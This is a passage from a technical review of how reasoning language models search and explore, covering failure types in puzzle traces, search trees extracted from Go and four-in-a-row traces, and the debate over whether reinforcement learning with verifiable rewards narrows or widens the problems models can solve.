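- Effectiveness: the search reaches at least one solution.
- Necessity: every position visited helps to find a solution or to rule out an alternative.

These conditions are strict in odd ways, and they fit exhaustive search better than skilled search. A lucky first guess satisfies all three, while a careful search that runs out of time fails on effectiveness. When the tree is large, good solvers have to use judgement to drop unpromising branches before reaching a dead end. This violates necessity, because the visits to those branches neither found a solution nor ruled anything out.

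Lu and colleagues also use a simple model to explain how an unsystematic solver can look competent. Suppose every decision has two options and the solver sometimes overlooks one. If q is the chance that it keeps the branch it needs at each decision, d is the depth of the tree and m is the number of solutions, then

chance of success = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
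|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

This solver would look almost perfect on a benchmark of problems with ten solutions and a depth of 20 or less. The formula exaggerates the plateau somewhat because it treats the solutions as independent. In a real tree, several solutions may lie beyond the same branch, and a solver that overlooks that branch misses all of them.

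To find out how real models fail, Lu and colleagues gave eight computational tasks to six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. They required a fixed notation for each reasoning step so that a program could compare the trace with a correct one. They sort the failures into eight types:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The model enters a position that the rules forbid, for example by using a number twice |
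| Procedure omission | It skips part of the tree or stops early |
| Incorrect backtracking | It returns to the wrong earlier position |
| State revisitation | It tries something it has already tried |
| Infinite self-loop | It repeats the same few steps until it runs out of tokens |
| State staleness | It works from a position that has since changed |
| Execution error | It plans a sensible step but miscalculates |
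| Unfaithful conclusion | Its final answer contradicts or omits what the trace found |

In one 24 puzzle with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, a model repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many expressions but recalled only a few when asked to list them all, so a model's own account of its search is a poor substitute for the trace.

The catalogue gives examples of each failure but doesn't establish how common it is. In the main quantitative test, the models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. All six models found a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. The test measures coverage of a known tree, but also whether a model can write a long list without making mistakes. The three smallest models had a limit of 32,768 tokens. Newer models may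 be able to handle longer lists.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that more recent reasoning models also fail on permutation puzzles, which a breadth-first program solves in under a tenth of a second. It attributes the failures to errors in tracking the current position, which accumulate as the trace gets longer. If that is right, a model can choose sensible branches and still fail because it is working from the wrong position.

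### Turning free text into a search tree

A fixed notation makes a trace easy to check, but it may change how the model searches. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) let models write freely and reconstructed the search tree afterwards. Their benchmark uses life-and-death problems from the board game Go, where the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones however the opponent replies. They tested models on 600 problems, with 200 each at easy, medium and hard levels. In one version the model chose from four possible first moves, and in the other it had to find the move itself.

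Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, converts each trace into a tree. Gemini reads the text in order and adds a node each time the reasoning model analyses a move, attaching it to the move it follows. When the reasoning model labels a line as won, lost or unclear, Gemini adds a node for that verdict. The nodes are numbered in order of appearance, and these numbers serve as timestamps.

Suppose a model considers move A in its trace, then the opponent's reply B, and concludes that A loses. It turns to move C, then goes back to A with a different reply, D. The tree has two candidate first moves, A and C, and two replies to A, B and D. The timestamps show a jump from A to C and another from C to A. Bai and colleagues count the second jump as backtracking because the model had visited A before.

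Two Go experts checked 300 of these trees against the original text. They accepted the list of candidate first moves in 98% of cases and the verdicts in 93%. Most disagreements came from vague wording, such as "this line" when the text had discussed several.

From each tree, the researchers count the candidates, the jumps between them and the greatest depth. They also calculate a search efficiency score:

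score = 100 × [0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R)]

W is the share of nodes spent on wrong first moves. F is 1 if the model explored the correct first move before any other, and 0 otherwise. R is 0 if the correct move came first, is higher the later it appeared, and is 1 if it never appeared. If a model explores four first moves and spends a quarter of its nodes on the correct one, it scores 62.5 when that move comes first and 27.5 when it comes second.

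The table shows results for some of the systems. KataGo is a Go program that uses a neural network to guide its search. Monte Carlo tree search is a conventional method, run here without a neural network to guide it. The last three columns are averages for the easy problems without options.

| System | Easy, four options (% correct) | Easy, no options (% correct) | Hard, no options (% correct) | Search efficiency | Candidates | Greatest depth |
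|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (summaries only) | 80 | 65 | 19 | 47 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52 | 28 | 4 | 26 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 40 | 16 | 7 | 20 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 38 | 13 | 6 | 16 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 17 | 5 | 19 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33 | 5 | 1 | 13 | – | – |
| KataGo | 97 | 49 | 43 | 53 | – | – |

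Every system did worse when it had to find the candidates itself. On the hard problems, no language model scored above 34% even when given four options, where guessing would score about 25%. Bai and colleagues conclude that even frontier models are far behind KataGo. That holds for the medium and hard problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat KataGo on the easy ones when no options were given.

The models rarely went back to an earlier candidate. On the easy problems without options, Kimi-K2.5 averaged 6.4 candidates and 6.5 jumps. Visiting 6.4 candidates once each takes 5.4 jumps, so about one jump per problem was a return. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives about one return per five problems. These figures don't count returns that added nothing new to the tree, or backtracking within the analysis of a single candidate.

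Across the language models, search efficiency correlated with accuracy at 0.91. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that models fail because they allocate their effort badly, but the efficiency score mixes knowledge of Go with skill at searching. A model that recognises the right move from the shape of the stones will explore it first, give it most of the nodes and score well with hardly any search. The large drop without options suggests that knowledge accounts for a good part of the score. When Bai and colleagues reviewed wrong answers, they also found that models had misread boards and lost track of stones.

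### Whether the written tree determines the move

Even a well-organised tree may not reflect how the model chose its move. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, examined this in four-in-a-row, a game where players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4 × 9 board. They extracted trees from 9,696 traces with a similar method, then compared formulas for predicting the model's move. One formula used the whole written tree and assumed that each side would choose its best reply. Another used only the position right after each candidate move.

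The short-sighted formula predicted better for every model analysed. On turns where the two formulas disagreed and one was right, the short-sighted one was right 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. The models wrote out future moves but seemed to make little use of them. Results from an experiment that involved deleting parts of the traces also suggested this. One reason for caution is that both formulas score positions with the same simple count of patterns on the board. If a model judges deep positions differently, the full-tree formula will predict badly even if the model uses its lookahead.

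Models that considered more first moves won more games, while looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered. The models looked about 1.8 moves ahead on average, compared with four to six for people in earlier research. This comparison is rough because earlier researchers inferred human depth from the moves people played, while the figure for models includes only what they wrote.

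Closed models are a problem for all of this work. Chen, Li and colleagues ran a tournament with 27 models but could analyse the traces of only 14, because the proprietary models return summaries that leave out intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues built trees from Gemini's summaries but excluded proprietary models from their rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest language model in the comparison, had trees with 9.6 nodes on the easy problems without options, while Kimi-K2.5's had 24.7. Gemini's search is the hardest to assess because its smaller trees could reflect either a more selective search or a summary that dropped most of the failed branches.

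### From puzzles to open problems

A Countdown player chooses the first move from a short list, whereas a mathematician can start a proof with any lemma, definition or change of notation. A contradiction in Sudoku proves that an earlier guess was wrong, but a failed attempt at a proof may only need a better idea. Lu and colleagues use puzzles for similar reasons. Open problems, they argue, have no standard procedure, the same step can be worded in many ways, and the solution space is too large to define the best path.

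The comparison between long searches and short attempts also depends on having a reliable checker that takes little compute. When Qin and colleagues replaced the checker with a majority vote on Countdown, many attempts did little better than one. The vote was at a disadvantage because a puzzle can have several correct solutions, but in research there is often no checker. Their models were also trained only on the puzzle, whereas a large reasoning model starts with broad knowledge from its earlier training. These results are therefore weak evidence about which method will work better on a mathematics problem.

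The finding about imitation is more likely to carry over to other fields, because a model trained to copy a search will also copy its weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues leave open whether the skill of searching carries over too. Lu and colleagues expect the failures they found to appear in real deployments, because many practical tasks share the puzzles' logic, but they don't test this. For tasks that do reduce to such puzzles, a model with access to a computer could write a short search program instead of working through the tree in prose. *The Deterministic Horizon* recommends this for exact search, but someone, or the model, must first specify the legal moves.

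## Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning

A researcher can compare a model before and after RLVR without a complete search tree, by giving both versions the same problems and seeing which ones each solves. Researchers use this comparison to debate whether RLVR leads a model to new solutions or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. If the second view is right, more training of the same kind will make models more reliable but won't enable them to solve harder problems.

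### The case for narrowing

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for the second view. For mathematics, they mainly compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) to versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. They also tested models trained for programming and for questions about images. Both versions of each model received the same prompt and made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem.

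The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. Results on programming and image questions followed much the same pattern.

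Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems to follow the change during training. They held out 821 similar problems for testing. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
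| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on held-out problems more than doubled and coverage barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, the model mostly got better at problems it had already practised. Pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, and held-out coverage fell by more than 4 points.

Yue and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the trained model's loss of coverage. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one as k increased. That run lasted only 220 steps because it required so much compute, so less training may account for some of the improvement. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is hard to reconcile with the idea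 that the penalty preserves the base model's variety. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered a little coverage, so lower randomness explains only part of the loss.

On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths all exist in the base model already. Their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. This test used only two problems, and a single decisive step can have little effect on perplexity. If a 1,000-token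 solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never produce the solution.

### Counting problems gained and lost

Average coverage can change little even when a model gains and loses many problems. Wu and colleagues therefore compare each model before and after training question by question. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which it produces at least one verified correct answer within a given number of attempts. A question can then be solved by both versions (kept), only after training (gained), only before training (lost), or by neither. For most models, they sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question.

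| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Unsolved by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The narrowing is clear for the ProRL and Skywork models but doubtful for Phi-4 and OLMo. Even if training had no effect on coverage, a model would gain and lose some questions by chance, in about equal numbers. Chance alone would almost never produce a split as uneven as 48 to 175, but it would produce one as uneven as 16 to 23 about a third of the time.

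The losses are also small compared with the gains in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model was right in 96% of single attempts and its base model in 12%, although both reached 100% coverage with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model was right in 28% of single attempts and the base model in 4%, but the trained model had lower coverage with 1,024 attempts (30% against 40%).

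Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions. The DAPO model solved more Minerva problems than the fine-tuned model with one attempt (41% against 36%) but fewer with 256 attempts (55% against 67%). Supervised fine-tuning caused no net loss of coverage on any of the six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced coverage on four and increased it on the two AIME sets. Further training on mathematics therefore does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

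### Looking for the change inside the network

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, addressed the dispute by examining the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. Du and colleagues trained a single dictionary on activations from all stages of a GRPO run so they could follow each feature throughout the run.

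Reinforcement learning substantially changed only about ten features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Du and colleagues added these features to the activations of the model from before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy under strict grading, which requires the right answer in the right format, rose from 5% to 19%, about level with the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy under lenient grading, which ignores format, changed only modestly, so much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. A further 2,000 training steps raised lenient accuracy from 30% to 41%.

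A separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 29 school-level problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token and that the trained model got right. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29. This supports the view that training mostly made existing solutions more likely, but the test was easy to pass because the base model's success rate on these problems already averaged 23.5% per attempt. Problems that the base model almost never solves would be a better test.

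### How the widening studies obtained a first reward

Standard GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem on which every rollout fails, as the theory predicts. The main studies that report wider coverage get around this in different ways.

ProRL, a method that Liu, Diao and colleagues published in 2025, relies mainly on longer training. They argue that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before new strategies could develop. Their starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring. It concentrates on groups with both right and wrong rollouts, sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability, and applies a KL penalty. It also periodically replaces the reference policy with a more recent version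 of the model, so the penalty stops pulling the model back to where it began. These measures keep the model's attempts varied for long enough that it may solve a problem that looked impossible, though they don't directly produce that first success.

The evidence for ProRL is mixed. On a few puzzles, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every sampling budget Wu and colleagues tried. But the trained model also has the worst balance of gains and losses among the larger comparisons in their table. Liu and three other ProRL authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, so the two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest.

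Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, provide the clearest case of widening. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write the factory as a program that can remove colours from the front of the tape and add others to the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape containing a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. The model is very unlikely to have seen worked examples, because the researchers invented the programming notation and the puzzles, and solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites.

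Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. As expected, training with ordinary GRPO did not help. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions, but the model could now occasionally solve a puzzle. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions, and the success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps. It then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole test set. The researchers call this jump "grokking", a term for sudden success after a long period without visible progress.

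Those 450 steps, with 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, contain about 346,000 attempts, or about 470 for each of the 742 training puzzles. All the puzzles belong to one narrow family, so a success on one could also help with the others.

Partial credit failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. Training on easier puzzles first could work instead, but only if they were the right kind. Training on another pattern-matching family led to near-complete success, while training on a similarly difficult family that treats colours as binary digits did not. In a separate experiment, a model trained to simulate bouncing balls could combine skills it had practised separately, with success rates of 60% to 70% on combinations it had almost never solved before. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of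 solution. The Manufactoria result refutes the claim that RLVR can never make a practically unreachable solution reliable. It is less clear whether the model learned a new way of reasoning, because it may have already known how to match patterns and only needed to learn to do it in an unfamiliar language.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model to help obtain the first reward. They had the current model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solved. The teacher wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the model learned to imitate them. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

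Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. It is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because Cai and colleagues do not report results for a model that received only the teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's traces widened coverage without reinforcement learning.

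Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, scored 15.2% on MATH500 in one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older, general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt, the answer format or a length limit probably lowered its score, and training that fixed such a problem would look like wider coverage. The counts of individual problems may also be unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues list 86 problems that the starting model never solved, but their percentages imply 53.

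Each of the three methods adds something that ordinary RLVR on a fixed set of hard problems lacks: much longer and more varied training, partial credit, or a teacher. Their results are therefore compatible with most of Yue and colleagues' measurements, but not with the stronger claim that the base model sets a permanent limit.

### A two-stage account

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides are right about different stages of training. For a simplified policy that chooses one token, v, they derive

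expected change in score = learning rate × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)]

where π is probability, A is advantage and the sum covers all the other tokens, u. If advantages are measured from the policy's average reward, the expression in square brackets reduces to A(v). This leaves the rule from the theory of narrowing: learning rate × probability × advantage.

Suppose a familiar strategy earns 0.8, a rare one earns 1 and wrong answers earn 0.

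| | Reward | Early probability | Early advantage | Late probability | Late advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar strategy | 0.8 | 0.45 | +0.43 | 0.99 | −0.002 |
| Rare strategy | 1 | 0.01 | +0.63 | 0.01 | +0.198 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0.54 | −0.37 | 0 | – |

Early on, the familiar strategy's score rises about 30 times as fast as the rare one's because the model uses it much more often. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage and associate it with shrinking coverage. Once the wrong answers are gone, the familiar strategy is slightly worse than average, so its score begins to fall and the rare one's rises. They call this the exploration stage.

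The second stage works only if the rare strategy receives a higher reward than the familiar one. With right-or-wrong rewards, two correct answers both receive 1, so in the late columns both advantages would be zero and nothing would change. Yao and colleagues respond that other terms in the training formula can weight correct answers differently. The rewards are more naturally read as measures of reliability, with the familiar strategy working four times in five and the rare one every time. On that reading, the account explains how prolonged training could replace a decent method with a better one, but not how a model first solves a problem it has never solved before.

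The timing in other studies doesn't fit the prediction well either. Coverage in Yue and colleagues' run was still falling at step 450, though the run may have been too short to show a later rise. In Wu and colleagues' study, coverage of the 2025 AIME and Minerva rose midway through training and ended below its starting point, whereas the predicted order was a fall followed by a rise.

Yao and colleagues mostly tested a remedy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of GRPO that learns only from rollouts with below-average rewards, which spreads probability over everything the model did not write. On the 2025 AIME, the resulting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model and the model trained with ordinary GRPO each solved 14. The ordinary GRPO model matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all three mathematics competitions tested, so the crossing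 that Yue and colleagues found, in which the base model overtakes the trained model given enough attempts, is common but not universal.

### What pass@k can establish

Lucky guesses are a serious problem when models are allowed very many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would hit a given answer 23% of the time in 256 attempts, 64% in 1,024 and almost always in 8,192. Language models don't guess evenly, but a model with more varied answers will be right by luck more often. RLVR tends to make final answers less varied, so this error favours the base model and exaggerates any narrowing caused by RLVR. It could affect Wu and colleagues' comparison on the 2024 AIME, where they report 93.3% coverage for a base model and 83.3% for ProRL after 8,192 attempts, a difference of three problems. Lucky guesses are even more likely on multiple-choice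 tests, where a score of 100% after 256 attempts is almost no evidence of reasoning.

To address this problem, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could occasionally guess their answers without reasoning, and the curves still crossed. They also read the traces behind the correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. Among the problems they could judge, they found at least one sound trace for five of six with the base model and four of six with the trained model.

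However, even careful readers can miss errors that happen to produce the right answer. In one trace that the paper presents as a correct example, the problem is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The base model sets up the right equation, but it gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when it adds the four group sizes, and 805 instead of 905 when it adds 437 and 468. The two mistakes cancel, so the answer, 73, is correct even though the solution is not valid. The programming results are better evidence for narrowing because lucky passes are rare in programming.

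Failures are also ambiguous, because a model that fails K independent attempts could still plausibly have a success rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/K), at the usual 95% confidence level. Cai and colleagues calculate that this limit is about 1.2% for 256 attempts. It is 4.6% for 64 attempts and 0.04% for 8,192. If training raises a success rate from 0.1% to 3%, a test with 256 attempts will usually show the problem as newly solved, although the base model could have solved it with more attempts. "Newly solved" therefore means only that the base model didn't solve the problem in the number of attempts tested. Sun and colleagues' result is stronger than most because 100 puzzles with 128 failures each make 12,800 failures, which puts the average success rate across the puzzles below about 0.03%.

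Many of the main comparisons also use very few problems. An AIME set has only 30, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a 10-point gap is a difference of three problems.

Another possible source of error is contamination, where test problems appear in a model's original training data. The 2024 AIME took place months before the release of Qwen2.5. If its problems were in the training data, the base model might recall an answer once in several hundred attempts, and this would be counted as reasoning ability. Yao and colleagues' base model solved 20 of the 2024 problems and 14 of the 2025 ones, which fits this explanation but could equally mean that the 2025 exam was harder. In Cai and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did slightly better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. Sun and colleagues' invented puzzles avoid contamination, but they are less like the mathematics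 that most of the dispute concerns.

All these comparisons used small models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs used a few thousand problems and lasted a few hundred steps. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the share of previously solved problems that models could still solve after reinforcement learning rose from 93% at 1.5 billion parameters to 99% at 14 billion. Larger models might narrow less, but these models also had different starting points and training recipes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release versions of their leading models from before reinforcement learning, so outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on those models.

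## Training experiments that steer or reward exploration

Ordinary RLVR seldom reinforces a rare strategy, because few rollouts contain one. Some researchers change the reward or the training objective to favor variety. Others change how the model generates rollouts so that unusual attempts appear more often. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems and models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and some of the reported gains amount to only a few more problems solved.

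### Rewarding uncertainty

The simplest change adds entropy to the objective:

J = average reward + λ × average entropy per token

where λ sets how much the uncertainty is worth. The bonus works directly against the fall in entropy that Cui and colleagues measured. But it rewards uncertainty about wording as much as uncertainty about method. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, also report that training became unstable when they gave their entropy term a weight above 0.01.

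Yang and colleagues describe a recent variant called ENT that adds a capped entropy term to the advantage. Training treats the term as a fixed number, so it changes the size of the updates at uncertain positions without directly pushing entropy up.

Wang and colleagues, who identified the forking tokens, restricted the updates to the uncertain tokens:

update = Σ m × advantage × gradient of the token's log probability

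where m is 1 if the entropy at that position is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. They set the threshold so that about a fifth of the tokens counted. This matched ordinary training on an 8-billion-parameter model and beat it on larger ones, so much of the useful learning seems to happen at the forks. The restriction does not reward variety, though. If every successful rollout takes the same turn at a fork, the update still makes that turn more likely.

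### Rewarding a group for one success

Other methods train on pass@k itself. If p is the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct, the objective for that problem is

J = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a small increase in p raises it by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 8, that factor is 7.5 when p is 0.01, 3.8 when p is 0.1 and only 0.06 when p is 0.5. Under the ordinary objective it is always 1. A pass@8 objective therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves and nearly stops training on a problem once the model solves it half the time, which leaves less pressure to narrow further.

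The formula depends only on the total chance of success, so a model with five correct strategies scores no better than an equally successful model with one. It also provides no signal when every rollout fails.

### Rewarding attempts for being different

A more direct approach is to measure how much the rollouts in a group differ. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, do this with the model's own activations. They average the last layer's activations over a rollout and compress the result to a list of 512 numbers, h. The reward is then

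reward = correctness + β × hᵀ M⁻¹ h

where M = λI + Σ h hᵀ, summed over the group. M is large in directions where many rollouts already point, so inverting it shrinks the bonus for one more rollout of the same kind. Suppose h had two numbers instead of 512, with λ = 1. If two rollouts have h = (1, 0) and a third has h = (0, 1), the first two earn β/3 each and the third earns β/2.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way reached the same coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) in 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained version did in 256. Tuyls and colleagues also report that coverage no longer fell below the base model's when the number of attempts was large. The formula gives the bonus to wrong rollouts too, so an unusual mistake gets a higher reward than a common one.

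Wan and colleagues restrict the bonus to correct rollouts:

reward = 1 + λ × min(d, c) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The cap c limits the bonus. The score d averages two measures, each between 0 and 1. One is the average distance between the rollout's embedding and those of the other rollouts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate small model computes to represent a text's meaning. The other measure is the share of the rollout's formulas that appear in no other rollout. A second term adds entropy along correct rollouts, with more weight on the unusual ones.

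They set λ to only 0.001, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct and have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the first three had failed. Without the bonus, all four would be zero. If one rollout does fail, the difference in correctness far outweighs the bonus. The method therefore mainly affects problems that the model already solves almost every time, where it makes ordinary correct solutions less likely.

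Averaged over 16 attempts and five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.8% with this method, 40.2% with DAPO and 39.6% with GRPO. It also outscored the base model at every number of attempts up to 64. It is less clear which part of the method is responsible, because the larger drop came from a different part in each model. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the diversity reward lowered the score by 5.4 points and removing the link between the two terms lowered it by 1.9. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the drops were 3.0 and 5.6 points.

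### Replaying solutions that training is erasing

A bonus cannot help a strategy that has stopped appearing in the rollouts. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, first used a simulation to see how often this happens. Their toy policy had 300 possible responses, of which 40 were correct, split evenly between two equally likely strategies. GRPO-style training made the probabilities of the two strategies diverge, faster when the groups were smaller.

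They then ran 900 simulations, some with unequal strategies at the start. In 92% of the simulations, one strategy fell below an average of one appearance per group within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those strategies rose back above that level in the next 200 steps. This supports the theoretical argument that a chance imbalance can become permanent. However, judging by its starting scores, the toy policy was already right more than 90% of the time, so the simulations describe a model that has nearly mastered a problem.

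Their remedy, Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), stores correct solutions before training begins. The base model attempts each training problem 128 times, and TAR keeps up to three correct solutions that are far apart in an embedding. During training, it compares how likely each stored solution is now with how likely it was at the start:

b = average over tokens of log [base probability ÷ current probability]

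replay weight = max(1 − exp(−b), 0)

A stored solution gets a weight of 0.2 if its tokens are now 20% less likely on average, and a weight of zero if they are at least as likely as before. Training then teaches the model to imitate each solution in proportion to its weight, mainly at the tokens that have lost the most probability.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, TAR averaged 41.2% pass@1 over six benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for GRPO, and 61.1% pass@8, compared with 60.2%. With the 0.5-billion-parameter version, pass@1 barely changed and pass@8 rose from 45.4% to 46.9%. The pass@8 gains are small, and eight attempts are too few to show whether a base model would overtake the trained models with more attempts.

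The better evidence is that models trained with TAR forgot between 0% and 4% of the base model's correct solutions, including solutions to problems outside the training set. Li and colleagues count a solution as forgotten if its total probability falls at least tenfold. This is a strict test, because in a 500-token solution each token's probability only has to drop by half a percent on average. But TAR can only preserve what the base model could already do. The smaller model failed all 128 attempts on a fifth of the training problems, so TAR had no correct solutions to replay for them.

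### Starting from an unfamiliar first step

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by having it continue some solutions begun by a smaller, weaker model, either Gemma-2-2B or LLaMA-3.2-1B. Qwen was more uncertain after one of Gemma's openings than after one of its own, but this difference disappeared within a few steps. They therefore cut each opening where Qwen's entropy dropped most sharply from one step to the next. During training, Qwen received an opening 20% of the time and only the problem otherwise.

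| Qwen2.5-7B, average of six benchmarks | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.8 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| GRPO with Gemma openings | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| GRPO with LLaMA openings | 38.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO with openings from Qwen2.5-7B itself | 38.1 | 68.8 |

The Gemma openings recovered about two-thirds of the coverage that GRPO had lost. Shen and colleagues call this an expansion of coverage, which is true compared with GRPO, but coverage was still below the base model's.

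DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 200 openings from each source and rated most of the small models' openings as misleading or offering no real guidance. Openings from Qwen models contained better mathematics but helped less. Shen and colleagues conclude that the openings help because they are unfamiliar, not because they give good advice. The result depends heavily on the settings. When the model received an opening 50% of the time instead of 20%, pass@128 fell to 67.9%, almost the same as with plain GRPO.

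MARGE (2025) guides exploration with the model's own earlier solutions. It starts new rollouts from intermediate points in them, so more of the attempts go into later steps. The success rate from each point also gives some idea of where a solution goes wrong. RLAD (2025) trains one model to write short abstractions, such as a technique or fact that might help with the problem, and another to solve the problem using them. Different abstractions give the second model different ideas to start from.

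### Shifting the activations

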